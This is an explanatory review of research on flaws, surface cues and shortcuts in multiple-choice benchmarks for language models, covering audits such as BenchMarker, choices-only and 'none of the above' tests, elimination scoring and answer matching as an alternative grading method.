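Flaws are rare in the exams in the last row, so a judge that never reported one would agree with the annotators more often than Gemini does, even though Gemini finds some of the flaws. The audit itself used the best model for each rule, so its judgements should be somewhat better than the middle row suggests. The rates below are still estimates, and differences between benchmarks are more trustworthy than exact percentages. For shortcuts, the annotators checked only whether the guessed question matched the real one, so their agreement doesn't confirm that a model used a cue.

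The audit covered up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. In seven of them, the team estimates that over 90% of items break at least two rules, which the nursing study called unacceptable. HellaSwag was the worst, with every item breaking at least two rules. Its task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a short text, and a language model wrote the wrong options. Benchmarks drawn from student exams had far fewer writing flaws, although more of their items were already online.

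Shortcuts were less common than writing flaws. BenchMarker flagged shortcuts in 31% of HellaSwag items and 12% of items in MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. Across all the benchmarks, the most common writing flaws were unclear or unfocused questions, grammatical mismatches and implausible distractors. The last two can help a test-taker guess the answer, while unclear questions mostly hinder them.

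Ten language models scored 75% on the items that broke two or more rules and 83% on the rest. As in Downing's exams, flaws were associated with lower scores overall. Removing the flawed items also moved some models up or down the ranking by up to two places. Models scored the same on items with and without shortcuts (77%), and removing the items with shortcuts left the ranking unchanged. The models may have made little use of the shortcuts when they could see the question. But the two groups contain different items, so the shortcuts may also have helped on items that were harder in other ways, which would hide their effect.

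### Repairs that added flaws

Several teams have published corrected versions of well-known benchmarks, and Balepur and colleagues ran BenchMarker on three of them. One of them, MMLU-Pro, adds distractors written by language models to make MMLU harder. The average score of the models tested fell from 79% to 63%, but the share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one right answer rose from 10% to 22%. One item asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero", and a new distractor reads "does not change". A model that picks the distractor loses the mark despite knowing the answer, so flawed items account for part of the fall in scores.

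GoldenSwag is a filtered version of HellaSwag. The filtering reduced the share of items with several right answers from 18% to 4% and the share with unequal option lengths from 52% to 43%. But the share with grammatical mismatches rose from 68% to 79%, and the shortcut rate rose from 31% to 34%. The third revision, MMLU-Redux, mainly corrects ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, and its rates of shortcuts and writing flaws hardly differ from MMLU's.

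The team also gave three language models a list of the flaws in TruthfulQA items and asked them to rewrite the items. The share of items with two or more flaws fell from 97% to 64–68%, but more than half of the rewritten items had a new flaw. Removing one cue can easily introduce another, as when a writer shortens the key and leaves it as the only option without a qualification.

### TruthfulQA without the questions

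TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Turner and Kurzeja (2025) showed that someone could in theory score 79.6% on its original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. They used two tricks on a sample of 256 items.

The first trick is to eliminate any option that implies another option. For example, if one option says that Jesus turned water into wine and another says that water can be turned into wine, the first can't be true unless the second is too. Since an item has only one correct answer, the first must be wrong. The second trick is to pick the odd one out, such as the only option that says nothing will happen. A simple decision tree counts how many options each trick leaves and guesses from the smaller set. Both tricks failed on only 37 of the 256 items.

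The 79.6% score depends on applying the tricks as Turner did when he labelled the items by hand. He credits Alex Cloud with pointing out a logical flaw in the first trick, so the score may be slightly too high. When the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the tricks, still without the questions, the tree scored 66.6%.

BenchMarker flagged shortcuts in only 6% of TruthfulQA items, which seems inconsistent with this result, but that rate is probably too low. Its models chose the correct answer from the options alone on 83% of the items, but the tool didn't count items where they also guessed the question, which they usually did. TruthfulQA options often repeat most of the question, as in "Nothing happens to you if you stare at your own reflection in a lake", so a model can easily infer the question and still choose the answer because it is the odd one out.

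Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) explain in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that they designed the benchmark for free-form answers. They wrote many reference answers as paraphrases of one another so that graders could recognize an answer in different wordings. The options repeat because the multiple-choice version reused those answers. After Turner's analysis, the three researchers released a version with one true and one false answer per question, matched in format and length where possible.

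This removed the two tricks but left other cues. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) measured six surface features of each of the 1,580 answers in the new version, including length, hedging and number of negations. A simple classifier using only these features correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false, where chance is 50%. Negation mattered most. According to the paper's web page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones, because the truthful reply to a question about a myth is often "No". More neutral questions would have fewer such answers, but the pattern would be hard to remove from a test of misconceptions without changing what it covers.

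Namjoo and colleagues applied the same six features to 13 other benchmarks, only some of them multiple-choice. They measured leakage as the probability that the classifier ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, which is 0.5 by chance. TruthfulQA scored 0.715. HaluEval QA, a test of whether models can recognize made-up answers, scored 0.973, because its made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and its accurate ones 2.3. The longer answer there is usually wrong, so a model that had learned from exam items to pick the longer answer would do badly. PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, scored only 0.509.

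### Are keys more common in text than distractors?

Some cues can't be found by looking only at the wording. If the options are Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, a test-taker can pick the most famous city without using features such as length or grammar. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, tested whether this strategy works on factual exam items, using university items in biopsychology and immunopharmacology and a public set of school-level science questions.

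They combined each item's options, without the stem, into a search query and retrieved the most closely related passages from a large body of text. They then assigned each passage to the option it resembled most. An option's prevalence was its share of the passages, so if 12 of 20 were assigned to the option "Paris", its prevalence would be 60%. Correct options were significantly more prevalent than distractors in all three sets of questions. With Wikipedia as the text, always choosing the most prevalent option scored up to 9.0% above random guessing.

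Distractors written by language models often showed patterns similar to those in expert-written distractors, so generating distractors automatically wouldn't necessarily remove this cue. Prevalence didn't reliably match how recognizable the terms were to people, so a model that has read far more text than any student might be able to use a cue that people can't. Zotos and colleagues measured the items, not the models. They searched Wikipedia, a mixed research collection and textbooks instead of the much larger web text that developers use for training.

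### Which cues do models use?

Evans and colleagues doubted that models had exploited the tricks in the original TruthfulQA. Models scored similarly on the old and new versions, and nearly all did slightly better on the new one. Evans and colleagues argued that capable models should have scored higher on the old version if its extra options had helped them narrow down the answer.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because guessing is easier with two options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 80% on the new version but only about 69% on the old one. If the odd-one-out trick gave it the right answer to half the questions it doesn't know on the old version, it would score 80% there too. A model could therefore score about the same on both versions and still use cues a fair amount on the old one.

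Changing the cue and leaving the question alone gives stronger evidence. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Generalization*, had GPT-4o write longer versions of the options in MMLU and in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They told it not to add hints. "Paris", for example, became "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine". They then lengthened either only the key or only one distractor. These are some of the MMLU scores:

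| Model | Original items | Longer key | One longer distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3% | 89.0% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% | 85.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.4% | 94.1% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 89.7% | 83.3% |

The numbers in the Qwen and Llama names are billions of parameters. The smallest model's accuracy fell 24 percentage points when a distractor was made longer, even though the question and the meaning of the options stayed the same. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only 2 points. The pattern was the same on ARC-Challenge, but the changes were smaller.

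The scores with a longer distractor are the cleaner evidence. GPT-4o had access to the right answer when it rewrote the options, so some longer keys might contain a hint. A manual check of 100 rewritten items found a problem in only one, but people might miss a subtle hint that a model can use. Such hints could help explain the gains with a longer key, but not why models choose the key less often when a distractor is longer.

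The models may have been choosing whichever option stood out, rather than responding to length itself. When Zhao and colleagues lengthened all the distractors and left the key short, models tended to choose the key. If they had preferred long options, they would have tended to choose the distractors.

All seven models in the study date from 2024 and answered without writing out any reasoning, so the results may not apply to newer models that reason first. But the models cover the sizes that researchers most often use in reward-training experiments, so a small model may begin training with a strong tendency to pick the option that stands out.

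Namjoo and colleagues tested whether models pick up cues from their training data. They trained nine kinds of classifier, some built on small language models, to tell true answers from false ones in the two-option version of TruthfulQA. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs with the cues reversed, so that the false answer opened with a negation, contained hedging or was longer, and the true answer was a plain statement. A classifier built on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 got 26.7% right, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

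They also trained the classifiers on 476 TruthfulQA pairs, after removing the pairs that did most to make the cues predictive. The Llama classifier's score on the reversed pairs rose to 45.0%, and four of the other eight classifiers also improved significantly. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same. The cues in the training data had therefore caused much of the failure. The Llama classifier's score was still below 50%, which suggests that it also treated some of the misconceptions as true or relied on cues that the cleaning had missed. These classifiers learned from labelled answers, whereas a model in RLVR must find cues by trying answers and receiving rewards.

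## Is eliminating wrong options a trick or a form of knowledge?

Ruling out two of four options raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50%, whatever the reason for rejecting them.

On the grapefruit item, the test-taker who knew only that the juice acts before the drug reaches the blood ruled out A (the kidneys) and D (the chilled juice). Only ruling out A takes any pharmacology. If A had been "It makes the tablet heavier", a person who had never heard of felodipine could also have ruled out both and had a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

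Suppose instead that the author had replaced A and D with "It helps the tablet dissolve" and "It makes the gut wall more porous". Both would happen before the drug reaches the blood, so the person who knew some pharmacology could no longer rule out any option. Their chance of guessing correctly would fall from 50% to 25%, although they know as much as before. Elimination can draw on real knowledge, but how much it raises the score depends on the distractors.

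### Giving credit for partial knowledge

In *Robustness of Number Right Elimination Testing (NRET) Scoring Method for Multiple-Choice Items*, Lau, Hong and colleagues (2014) object that ordinary right-or-wrong marking treats lucky guesses as full knowledge and partial knowledge as ignorance. They argue that partial knowledge deserves credit because people at work often have to make decisions before they know everything.

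The usual correction for guessing calculates the score as right − wrong/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of options per item. The earlier test-taker who knew 40 of 100 four-option items averaged 55 right and 45 wrong, so the corrected score is 55 − 45/3 = 40. If the same person can rule out two options on each of the other 60 items, 30 guesses are right and 30 are wrong on average, and the corrected score is 70 − 30/3 = 60. The formula cancels the average gain from blind guessing but leaves the 20 marks gained by eliminating options.

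Under elimination scoring, test-takers show their partial knowledge directly by crossing out every option they consider wrong. Coombs proposed the method in 1953 and tested it with Milholland and Womer in 1956. On a four-option item, test-takers gain 1 point for each wrong option they cross out and lose 3 for crossing out the correct answer. The table compares the three methods on one such item.

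| What the test-taker knows | Ordinary marking (average) | Correction for guessing (average) | Elimination scoring (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| That two options are wrong | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| That one option is wrong | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1 |
| Nothing | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing, and wrongly rejects the key | 0 | −1/3 | −3 |

Jennings and Bush (2006), in *A Comparison of Conventional and Liberal (Free-Choice) Multiple-Choice Tests*, analyse an equivalent method in which test-takers may tick several options and lose 1/(*k* − 1) of a mark for each wrong one. Someone who has narrowed four options to two ticks both and gets 2/3 of a mark every time. The person in the example would always score 80, whereas under ordinary marking they would average 70, with a standard deviation of about 4 from luck alone.

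The practical benefits are less clear. According to Lau and colleagues, the 1956 study found that elimination scores were more reliable than ordinary ones, but three studies in the 1970s found no statistically significant improvement. Lau's team gave 449 Malaysian pupils aged 13 and 14 a hybrid test, in which they chose an answer and could also cross out others. The hybrid scores were more reliable than ordinary scores in both mathematics and science. However, the team calculated all the scores from answers given under the hybrid's instructions, so the study doesn't show how the pupils would have behaved on an ordinary test. *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* (1997) found no method that was best for every kind of content.

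Balepur and colleagues, in their position paper on benchmarks, recommend elimination scoring and penalties for wrong answers when testing language models. They note that such methods are rare in human exams, partly because they may make students anxious, a problem they don't think applies to models. But these methods don't record why a test-taker rejected an option, so under elimination scoring, crossing out two absurd distractors earns the same 2 points as crossing out two plausible ones.

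### How many options does an item need?

If almost everyone can discard one of four options, the item works like a three-option item. Michael Rodriguez concluded in a 2005 meta-analysis of 80 years of research that three options are usually enough. With three, item writers don't have to pad the list with absurd distractors, and test takers have time to answer more items in the same exam. Blind guessing succeeds more often with three options than with four, but no more often than guessing among the three that remain after dismissing an absurd fourth.

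Adding options makes elimination harder only if the new distractors are plausible. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per item, but a larger share of its items have implausible distractors than in MMLU.

### Working backwards

In mathematics, a test-taker can sometimes find the key by trying each option in the problem. For example:

> Which number satisfies *x*² − 5*x* = 14?
>
> A. 2
> B. 5
> C. 7
> D. 9

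Someone who can't solve quadratic equations can substitute 7, find that 49 − 35 = 14, and choose C. They have shown without guessing that 7 is a solution. But checking a solution is a different skill from finding one, so if the item is meant to measure whether students can solve quadratic equations, working backwards gives them marks for the wrong skill. The item writer could prevent this by asking for the sum of the two solutions, because substituting that number into the equation wouldn't show whether it was right.

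### Removing the key

To test how much language models depend on elimination, several teams have replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers". On the grapefruit item, a model that has learned about the gut enzyme should choose the new option because B is gone. A model that can only rule out A and D is left with C and "none". A model that picks the option that seems least wrong will probably choose C. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that language models often answer this way.

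Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the key in 13,346 MMLU items and in 950 items from a private Spanish university entrance exam. Models lost an average of 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. These are some of the results on the English MMLU items:

| Model | Original items | Key replaced |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% |
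| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% |

Sánchez Salido and colleagues attribute the losses to memorization, because a model can't recall "none of the other answers" from having seen the question before. The smaller loss on the private exam fits that explanation, although the two exams also differ in other ways. A weakness of their design is that "none" is always correct, so a test-taker who noticed this could score 100% without reading the questions.

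*WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) avoided this by replacing one randomly chosen option with "None of the above", so the original correct answer usually stayed. Across 18 open-weight models and six benchmarks, average accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points, with a range of 7 to 20. Random replacement removes the correct answer from only a quarter of four-option items. If the whole loss came from those items, accuracy on them must have fallen by very roughly 50 points.

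Written reasoning did not reliably prevent the loss. On three versions of MMLU, accuracy fell by 5.2 points on average when models reasoned first and by 5.6 when they answered directly. But two small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length, lost only 2.0 and 2.5 points when they reasoned.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report a smaller but more carefully checked test in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (*JAMA Network Open*). They replaced the correct option in 100 medical exam items with "None of the other answers" and kept the 68 items for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the correct answer. All six models reasoned before answering. Accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1, from 96% to 79% for o3-mini and from 81% to 43% for Llama 3.3 70B. The other three models fell by 26 to 37 points. The individual figures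 are imprecise because there were so few items. For example, the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's loss runs from about 3 to 19 points.

### Does "none of the above" confuse models that know the answer?

A model might know the answer and still avoid "none of the above". This option is common on exams but seldom correct, so avoiding it is a sensible test-wise habit. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option items, which suggests that it avoided the option.

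Both people and models do worse on multiple-choice questions when "none of the above" is the correct answer. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which this lowered students' average score from 61% to 42%. In the paper's own tests of 28 models on MMLU, the average fell from 74% to 35% when "none of the above" replaced the correct answer, and to 67% when it replaced a wrong one.

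Some of the loss depends on wording. Llama 8B chose the correct option 32% of the time when that option was worded "None of the above" but only 13% when it was worded "Answer not found". Tam and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on items that included "none of the above", using pairs of right and wrong responses. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 58% when "none" was the correct answer and stayed at about 63% on ordinary items. But its accuracy fell from 64% to 55% when "none" was a wrong option, so the model had probably become more willing to choose "none" rather than more knowledgeable.

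Unsuitable items account for another part of the loss. Many exams ask for the best answer, so removing it can make the second-best answer defensible. The clinician who checked Bedi's 100 items excluded 32. Elhady and colleagues left about 20% of the items in their MMLU-type benchmarks unchanged for this reason. Tam and colleagues judged only about half of MMLU's social science items and three-quarters of its science and mathematics items suitable, whereas Sánchez Salido and colleagues kept about 95% of MMLU. Their 57% figure may therefore include some reasonable answers that were marked wrong.

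Mathematics avoids much of this ambiguity, and Tam and colleagues found a loss of only 18% in college mathematics, compared with 66% in business ethics. They suggest that models calculate an answer before looking for it among the options. But a model that tested each option against the problem would also do well, because it would find that none of the remaining options fits. The small loss therefore doesn't show that the models can solve the problems without options.

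Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, answer part of the objection with a test of newer models. They removed the correct option from 1,118 mathematics items in MMLU-Pro and let models abstain. For each model, they considered only the items it had answered correctly in every repeated run with the correct option present. They told the models to abstain if no option was valid, and that a correct choice would score 4 points, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0. Even so, GPT-5 chose a wrong option in 10% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 19% and Gemini 3 Flash in 9%.

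The instructions made a large difference. Gemini 3 Flash chose a wrong option in 31% of cases when the prompt gave only the scoring rule. The size of the penalty hardly mattered for most models. Guessing raises the expected score if an option has more than a 1 in 5 chance of being right with a penalty of 1 point, or more than 1 in 3 with a penalty of 2. A model that weighed these odds should have abstained more often under the higher penalty. Models may choose wrong options more often outside mathematics. GPT-5-mini did so in 42% of cases on a mixed set of MMLU items that it had reliably answered.

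Models don't always avoid "none of the above." In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), they chose it for 93–100% of lists that contained only random wrong options. When the lists contained the questions' own distractors, they chose it 79–88% of the time on the HotpotQA benchmark but only 7–37% of the time on ECtHR. Plausible distractors evidently account for much of the difficulty.

### Measuring elimination without a "none" option

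Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, make elimination harder while keeping the correct answer among the options. They combine the options from several questions about the same passage into one list and ask the model to match each question with its answer. Five four-option questions give a list of 20. A model that recognizes the right answer should still find it, but one that relied on ruling out a question's three wrong options now has to rule out many more plausible ones. Eltahir and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy the elimination credit.

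On QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 96% to 92%, while Qwen2.5 7B fell from 70% to 47%. The models answered without extended reasoning, so the losses might be smaller if they could think first. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with correct answers to questions about other passages, every text model scored at least as well as on the original items, so long lists of options alone don't explain the losses.

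The elimination credit, like the grapefruit example, mixes partial knowledge with test-wiseness. A weak model may have rejected the original distractors because it understood part of the passage or because they were poorly written, and its accuracy would fall in either case. Still, the results suggest that ordinary scores overstate how often weaker models recognize the right answer, so the small models in most reward-training experiments probably gain a good deal from elimination before training starts.

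## How do models score when the question or the options are hidden?

Researchers can also hide part of an item without rewording the rest. If a model scores above chance without seeing the question, the options contain information about the correct answer. If its score falls sharply when the options are hidden, it relied on them for part of its original score.

### Two procedures and their baselines

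In a choices-only test, a model sees the answer options but not the question. Balepur and colleagues print one model response to an item from ARC, the school science benchmark, with the options oil, coal, trees and aluminum. The model identified trees as the only renewable resource on the list, guessed that the question asked for one, and chose trees.

The simplest baseline is blind guessing, but always choosing the letter that is most often correct can score slightly higher. If C is correct on 30% of items, a model that always answers C scores 30% without reading anything. Luck also matters in small tests. On 1,000 four-option items, blind guessing usually scores between 22% and 28%.

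*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) adds a baseline that picks whichever option was most often correct in its training set of old exam items, without using the stem. It scored about 28%. The paper also includes a shuffled control that pairs each stem with the options of a different item. A model that answers from the stem should fall to chance on these items, while one that relies on the options alone should score about as well as before.

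In a stem-only test, a person, a program or another model must compare the written answer with the key. Blind guessing almost never succeeds, so a right answer is better evidence of knowledge than choosing the right letter, although the model may have memorized the answer. An answer marked wrong is harder to interpret because the model may not know the subject, the stem may allow several good answers, or the grader may have rejected a correct answer because of its wording.

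The choices-only test descends from a 2018 method for checking natural language inference tasks, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Adam Poliak and colleagues trained "hypothesis-only" models on just the second sentence, called the hypothesis. These models often did better than always guessing the most common answer, so the hypotheses contained cues. But a model that could answer from the hypothesis alone might still use both sentences when it had them, and in 2022 Neha Srikanth and Rachel Rudinger reported that such models did use the first sentence. Choices-only tests likewise can't show that a model ignores the question when it has it, and the SAT studies without passages had the same limit.

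### Choosing without the question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, ran the test on four open-weight models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. They put a few solved examples in each prompt but did no further training. Across ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, the models scored higher than they would have by always choosing the most common answer letter in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest margin was 33 percentage points, for Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag.

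The team then tested three explanations. The first was that the models had memorized the answer letters. The team showed them each question with four copies of the right answer, with four blank options, or with no options. Only a model that remembered the letter could do well, and the models beat the baseline only once, by a small margin. Memorized letters are therefore an unlikely explanation, but a model could still have remembered the text of the right answer.

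The second explanation was that models find some options more plausible in themselves, without comparing them with the others. To test this, the team showed models each option alone and asked whether it was correct. On ARC and MMLU, models scored lower this way than when they saw all the options together, so they probably gained something from comparing them.

The third explanation was that models work out the missing question. The team asked Llama 2 to write a question that fit the options and then answer it. In 43 ARC cases, the model chose the correct answer and wrote a question that one of the options could answer. In 42% of those cases, its question had the same meaning as the original.

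*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* extends this work to 12 newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Balepur and colleagues drew 1,000 items from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark. Every model scored well above chance with the questions hidden, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

Each model answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. Reasoning raised choices-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. It helped more often when the model could see the stem, though the paper is inconsistent about how often: the introduction says 27 combinations and the results section says 25, describing those gains as significant. These are some of the choices-only scores:

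| Model | ARC, direct | ARC, reasoning | MMLU, direct | MMLU, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 45.3% |
| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 40.4% |

Setting GPT-5 Mini to reason for longer made its responses much longer but raised its choices-only accuracy only slightly. These models seem able to get most of what they can from the options without any written reasoning.

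The researchers prompted models to use "any strategy necessary". With a standard exam prompt, some scores fell, mainly because models declined to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, dropped from 48.4% to 41.3% on ARC. The original scores are therefore closer to what a model can do when told to guess than to what it does by default.

### What the written reasoning suggests

The researchers classified 180 ARC responses from three of the strongest models by strategy. Responses that used shallow cues, such as picking the "messiest" number, were less likely to be correct than the others. On MMLU, no strategy predicted whether a response was correct.

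Many responses included a guess at the hidden question, and those with an accurate guess were more likely to choose the correct answer. On ARC, the guess matched the original question in 83% of successes and 9% of failures. On MMLU, it matched in 77% and 13%. We would expect this if models often succeed by reconstructing the question and then answering it. However, no experiment varied the guesses to test this, and options that reveal the question may also make the correct answer easier to spot in other ways.

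A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its answer, so Balepur and colleagues checked how well the two matched. GPT-5 correctly inferred the model's choice from its reasoning more than 90% of the time. The team also altered the options of 42 items, such as by duplicating the correct option or replacing it with nonsense, and the models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. The team treats the reasoning as "soft evidence", which seems about right, since a model could mention an odd option and still choose for some other reason.

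They also confirmed one shallow strategy, picking the odd one out, by changing one of a question's options. The question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a kitchen item that was also correct, the model chose the glass bottle as the odd one out.

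### How much information do the options contain?

A model that hasn't been trained to answer from the options alone may miss cues it could learn to use. To estimate how much a model could learn, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3 4B to predict the correct answer from the options alone, then tested it on items left out of that training. The last column shows the score as a share of the distance from chance to 100%, so that benchmarks with different numbers of options can be compared.

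| Benchmark | Chance | Trained on options alone | Distance from chance to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

GoldenSwag did worst, although it was filtered from HellaSwag partly to be harder to answer without the question. The filter used prompted models, which evidently missed patterns that a trained model could learn. TruthfulQA's new version also did badly, despite its matched pairs of answers.

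On MMLU-Pro, the same Qwen model scored 23% before this training, so training on labelled answers taught it to gain another 18 points from the options. In one biology question, the correct answer lists six cell components and every wrong option lists three or fewer. Some of the 41% could also reflect knowledge, since a model can reject an option that states something false without seeing the question.

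*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared MMLU and MMLU-Pro using prompted models and found the reverse. Most models gained less from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's, after adjusting for the number of options. The two results are compatible if the distractors that a language model added to MMLU-Pro follow a pattern that models rarely use until they are trained on it. Prompted models' choices-only scores would then understate what a model could learn from rewards on those items.

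Surface cues are an unlikely explanation for one of Raman and colleagues' results. All but one of their reasoning models scored above 80% on PIQA when given only the options. Chance is 50%, because each PIQA item offers two ways to do an everyday task. Namjoo and colleagues' classifier barely separated PIQA's right answers from its wrong ones using surface features. The reasoning models' scores more likely came from knowledge of which method would work, or from training text that contained the items.

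### Answering without the options

Choices-only tests were just one part of Raman and colleagues' study, which covered 27 models and 15 benchmarks in science, mathematics, economics and other subjects. They compared five ways of presenting an item:

- the options without the stem
- the stem with the options, so that the model can reason about both
- the stem alone, with a free answer
- the stem first, with the options appearing only after the model has reasoned
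- a version with "none of the above", which replaced the key in 1/*k* of the items and a distractor in the rest

To measure how much the options helped, they defined exploitation, *E*, as

> E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

where A_MC is accuracy with the options, A_FT is accuracy on free-text answers and *k* is the number of options. The formula compares a model with someone who knows the answers it can produce unaided and guesses blindly on the rest. Suppose a model scores 90% with four options and 60% without. Someone who knew 60% of the answers and guessed the others would average 60 + 40/4 = 70%. The model scored 20 percentage points more, so *E* is 0.20.

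*E* includes every benefit of the options except blind guessing. Suppose another model also knows 60% of the answers, and knows enough about the subject to rule out two options on each remaining item. It would score 80% with the options, and *E* would be 0.10 even though it used no cues. "Exploitation" therefore includes partial knowledge as well as test-wiseness.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters typically scored 30–40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and reasoning models gained even more. OpenAI's o3 was an exception because it scored 77% on free answers, so it could gain at most 23 points. A model that knew 77% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 83% on four-option items, so o3's *E* could not exceed 0.17.

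The same ceiling affects other comparisons. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with the options, so those that gave better free answers automatically had a lower *E*. The three reasoning models with the highest *E* each had fewer than 14 billion parameters, but their *E* may be high only because their free answers were worse.

### Does it matter when the model sees the options?

Most of what reasoning models gain from seeing the options must come from something other than working out a nearly right answer and picking the closest option. Raman and colleagues looked at items that a model got right with the options and wrong without them. For reasoning models, the option closest to the wrong free answer was correct in only about 23% of these cases.

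The fourth format helps narrow this down. Models that don't normally reason at length can write out their reasoning from the question alone, then see the options and immediately choose a letter. They can match their answer to an option but can't reason about the options. Qwen3 models can also take this test because users can switch off reasoning for the second step.

The researchers subtracted each model's choices-only accuracy from its ordinary score, and subtracted chance accuracy from its score in the fourth format. After these adjustments, all but one of the models compared still did better when they could see the options while reasoning. The Qwen3 models gained the most. A large part of the benefit therefore comes from using the question and the options together, which a choices-only test can't measure.

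Chandak and colleagues reproduce an MMLU-Pro item that shows how seeing the options can help a model. It asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion. The correct answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Without the options, Gemma 3 27B calculated the change for the gas alone and answered 2.89 J/K. None of the ten options is 2.89, so a model that sees them can tell that it has made a mistake and try again. It might then remember to include the surroundings, or just notice that 0 is the only option without a unit.

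Chandak and colleagues found that models write longer responses when they have the options. The models usually tried to solve the problem first, and if their answer wasn't on the list, they started again or examined each option. The list thus lets them check their work. Checking this way may take knowledge of physics, but a user who asks an open question doesn't provide a list of options.

The "none of the above" version interferes with the check, because a model's answer can be missing from the options and still be correct. Raman and colleagues found that reasoning models scored 2 to 15 points lower than on ordinary multiple choice when they reasoned from the question alone before seeing this version of the options.

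In the choices-only test, the lead of reasoning models over other models fell from 12.6 to 5.3 points when "none of the above" was among the options. The reasoning models chose it on 56% of the items, although it was correct on only 25%, and their reasoning often described the item as a trick question. Choosing it at random on half the items would by itself roughly halve any lead, so the drop doesn't show that their lead had depended on seeing the correct answer.

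### Grading free answers

Every correct free answer that the grader rejects makes the options look more helpful than they are. If the model in the earlier example answered 70% of the items correctly but the grader accepted only 60%, its true *E* is 0.125, not 0.20. With four options, each percentage point of wrongly rejected answers adds 0.0075 to *E*.

Raman and colleagues graded free-form answers with a short program. For numbers, it rounds the correct answer to as many decimal places as the model gave and then requires an exact match. If the correct answer is 2.89 and the model answers 2.887, the program marks it wrong, though the model could easily choose 2.89 from a list. The program compares other answers as algebraic expressions, which works better for formulas than for phrases.

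If strict grading marked an answer like 2.887 wrong, it would count as a case where the closest option was the key. Such cases made up only about a quarter of the reasoning models' gains, which limits how much strict grading of numbers could explain. The share was much higher for some other models, including 86% for Gemma 3 12B, so strict grading could explain more of their gains.

Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching instead. The model being tested answers the question without seeing the options. A second model is then given the question, the response and the correct answer, and decides whether the response means the same as the correct answer. This is easier than judging a response without the correct answer, because the second model doesn't have to solve the problem.

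They first checked the method on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems whose free-form answers a program can reliably verify. They used Scott's pi to measure agreement. Like Cohen's kappa, it is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Way of marking Qwen2.5 7B on MATH | Agreement with the true marks |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model | 0.97 |
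| DeepSeek-V3 judging without the key | 0.72 |
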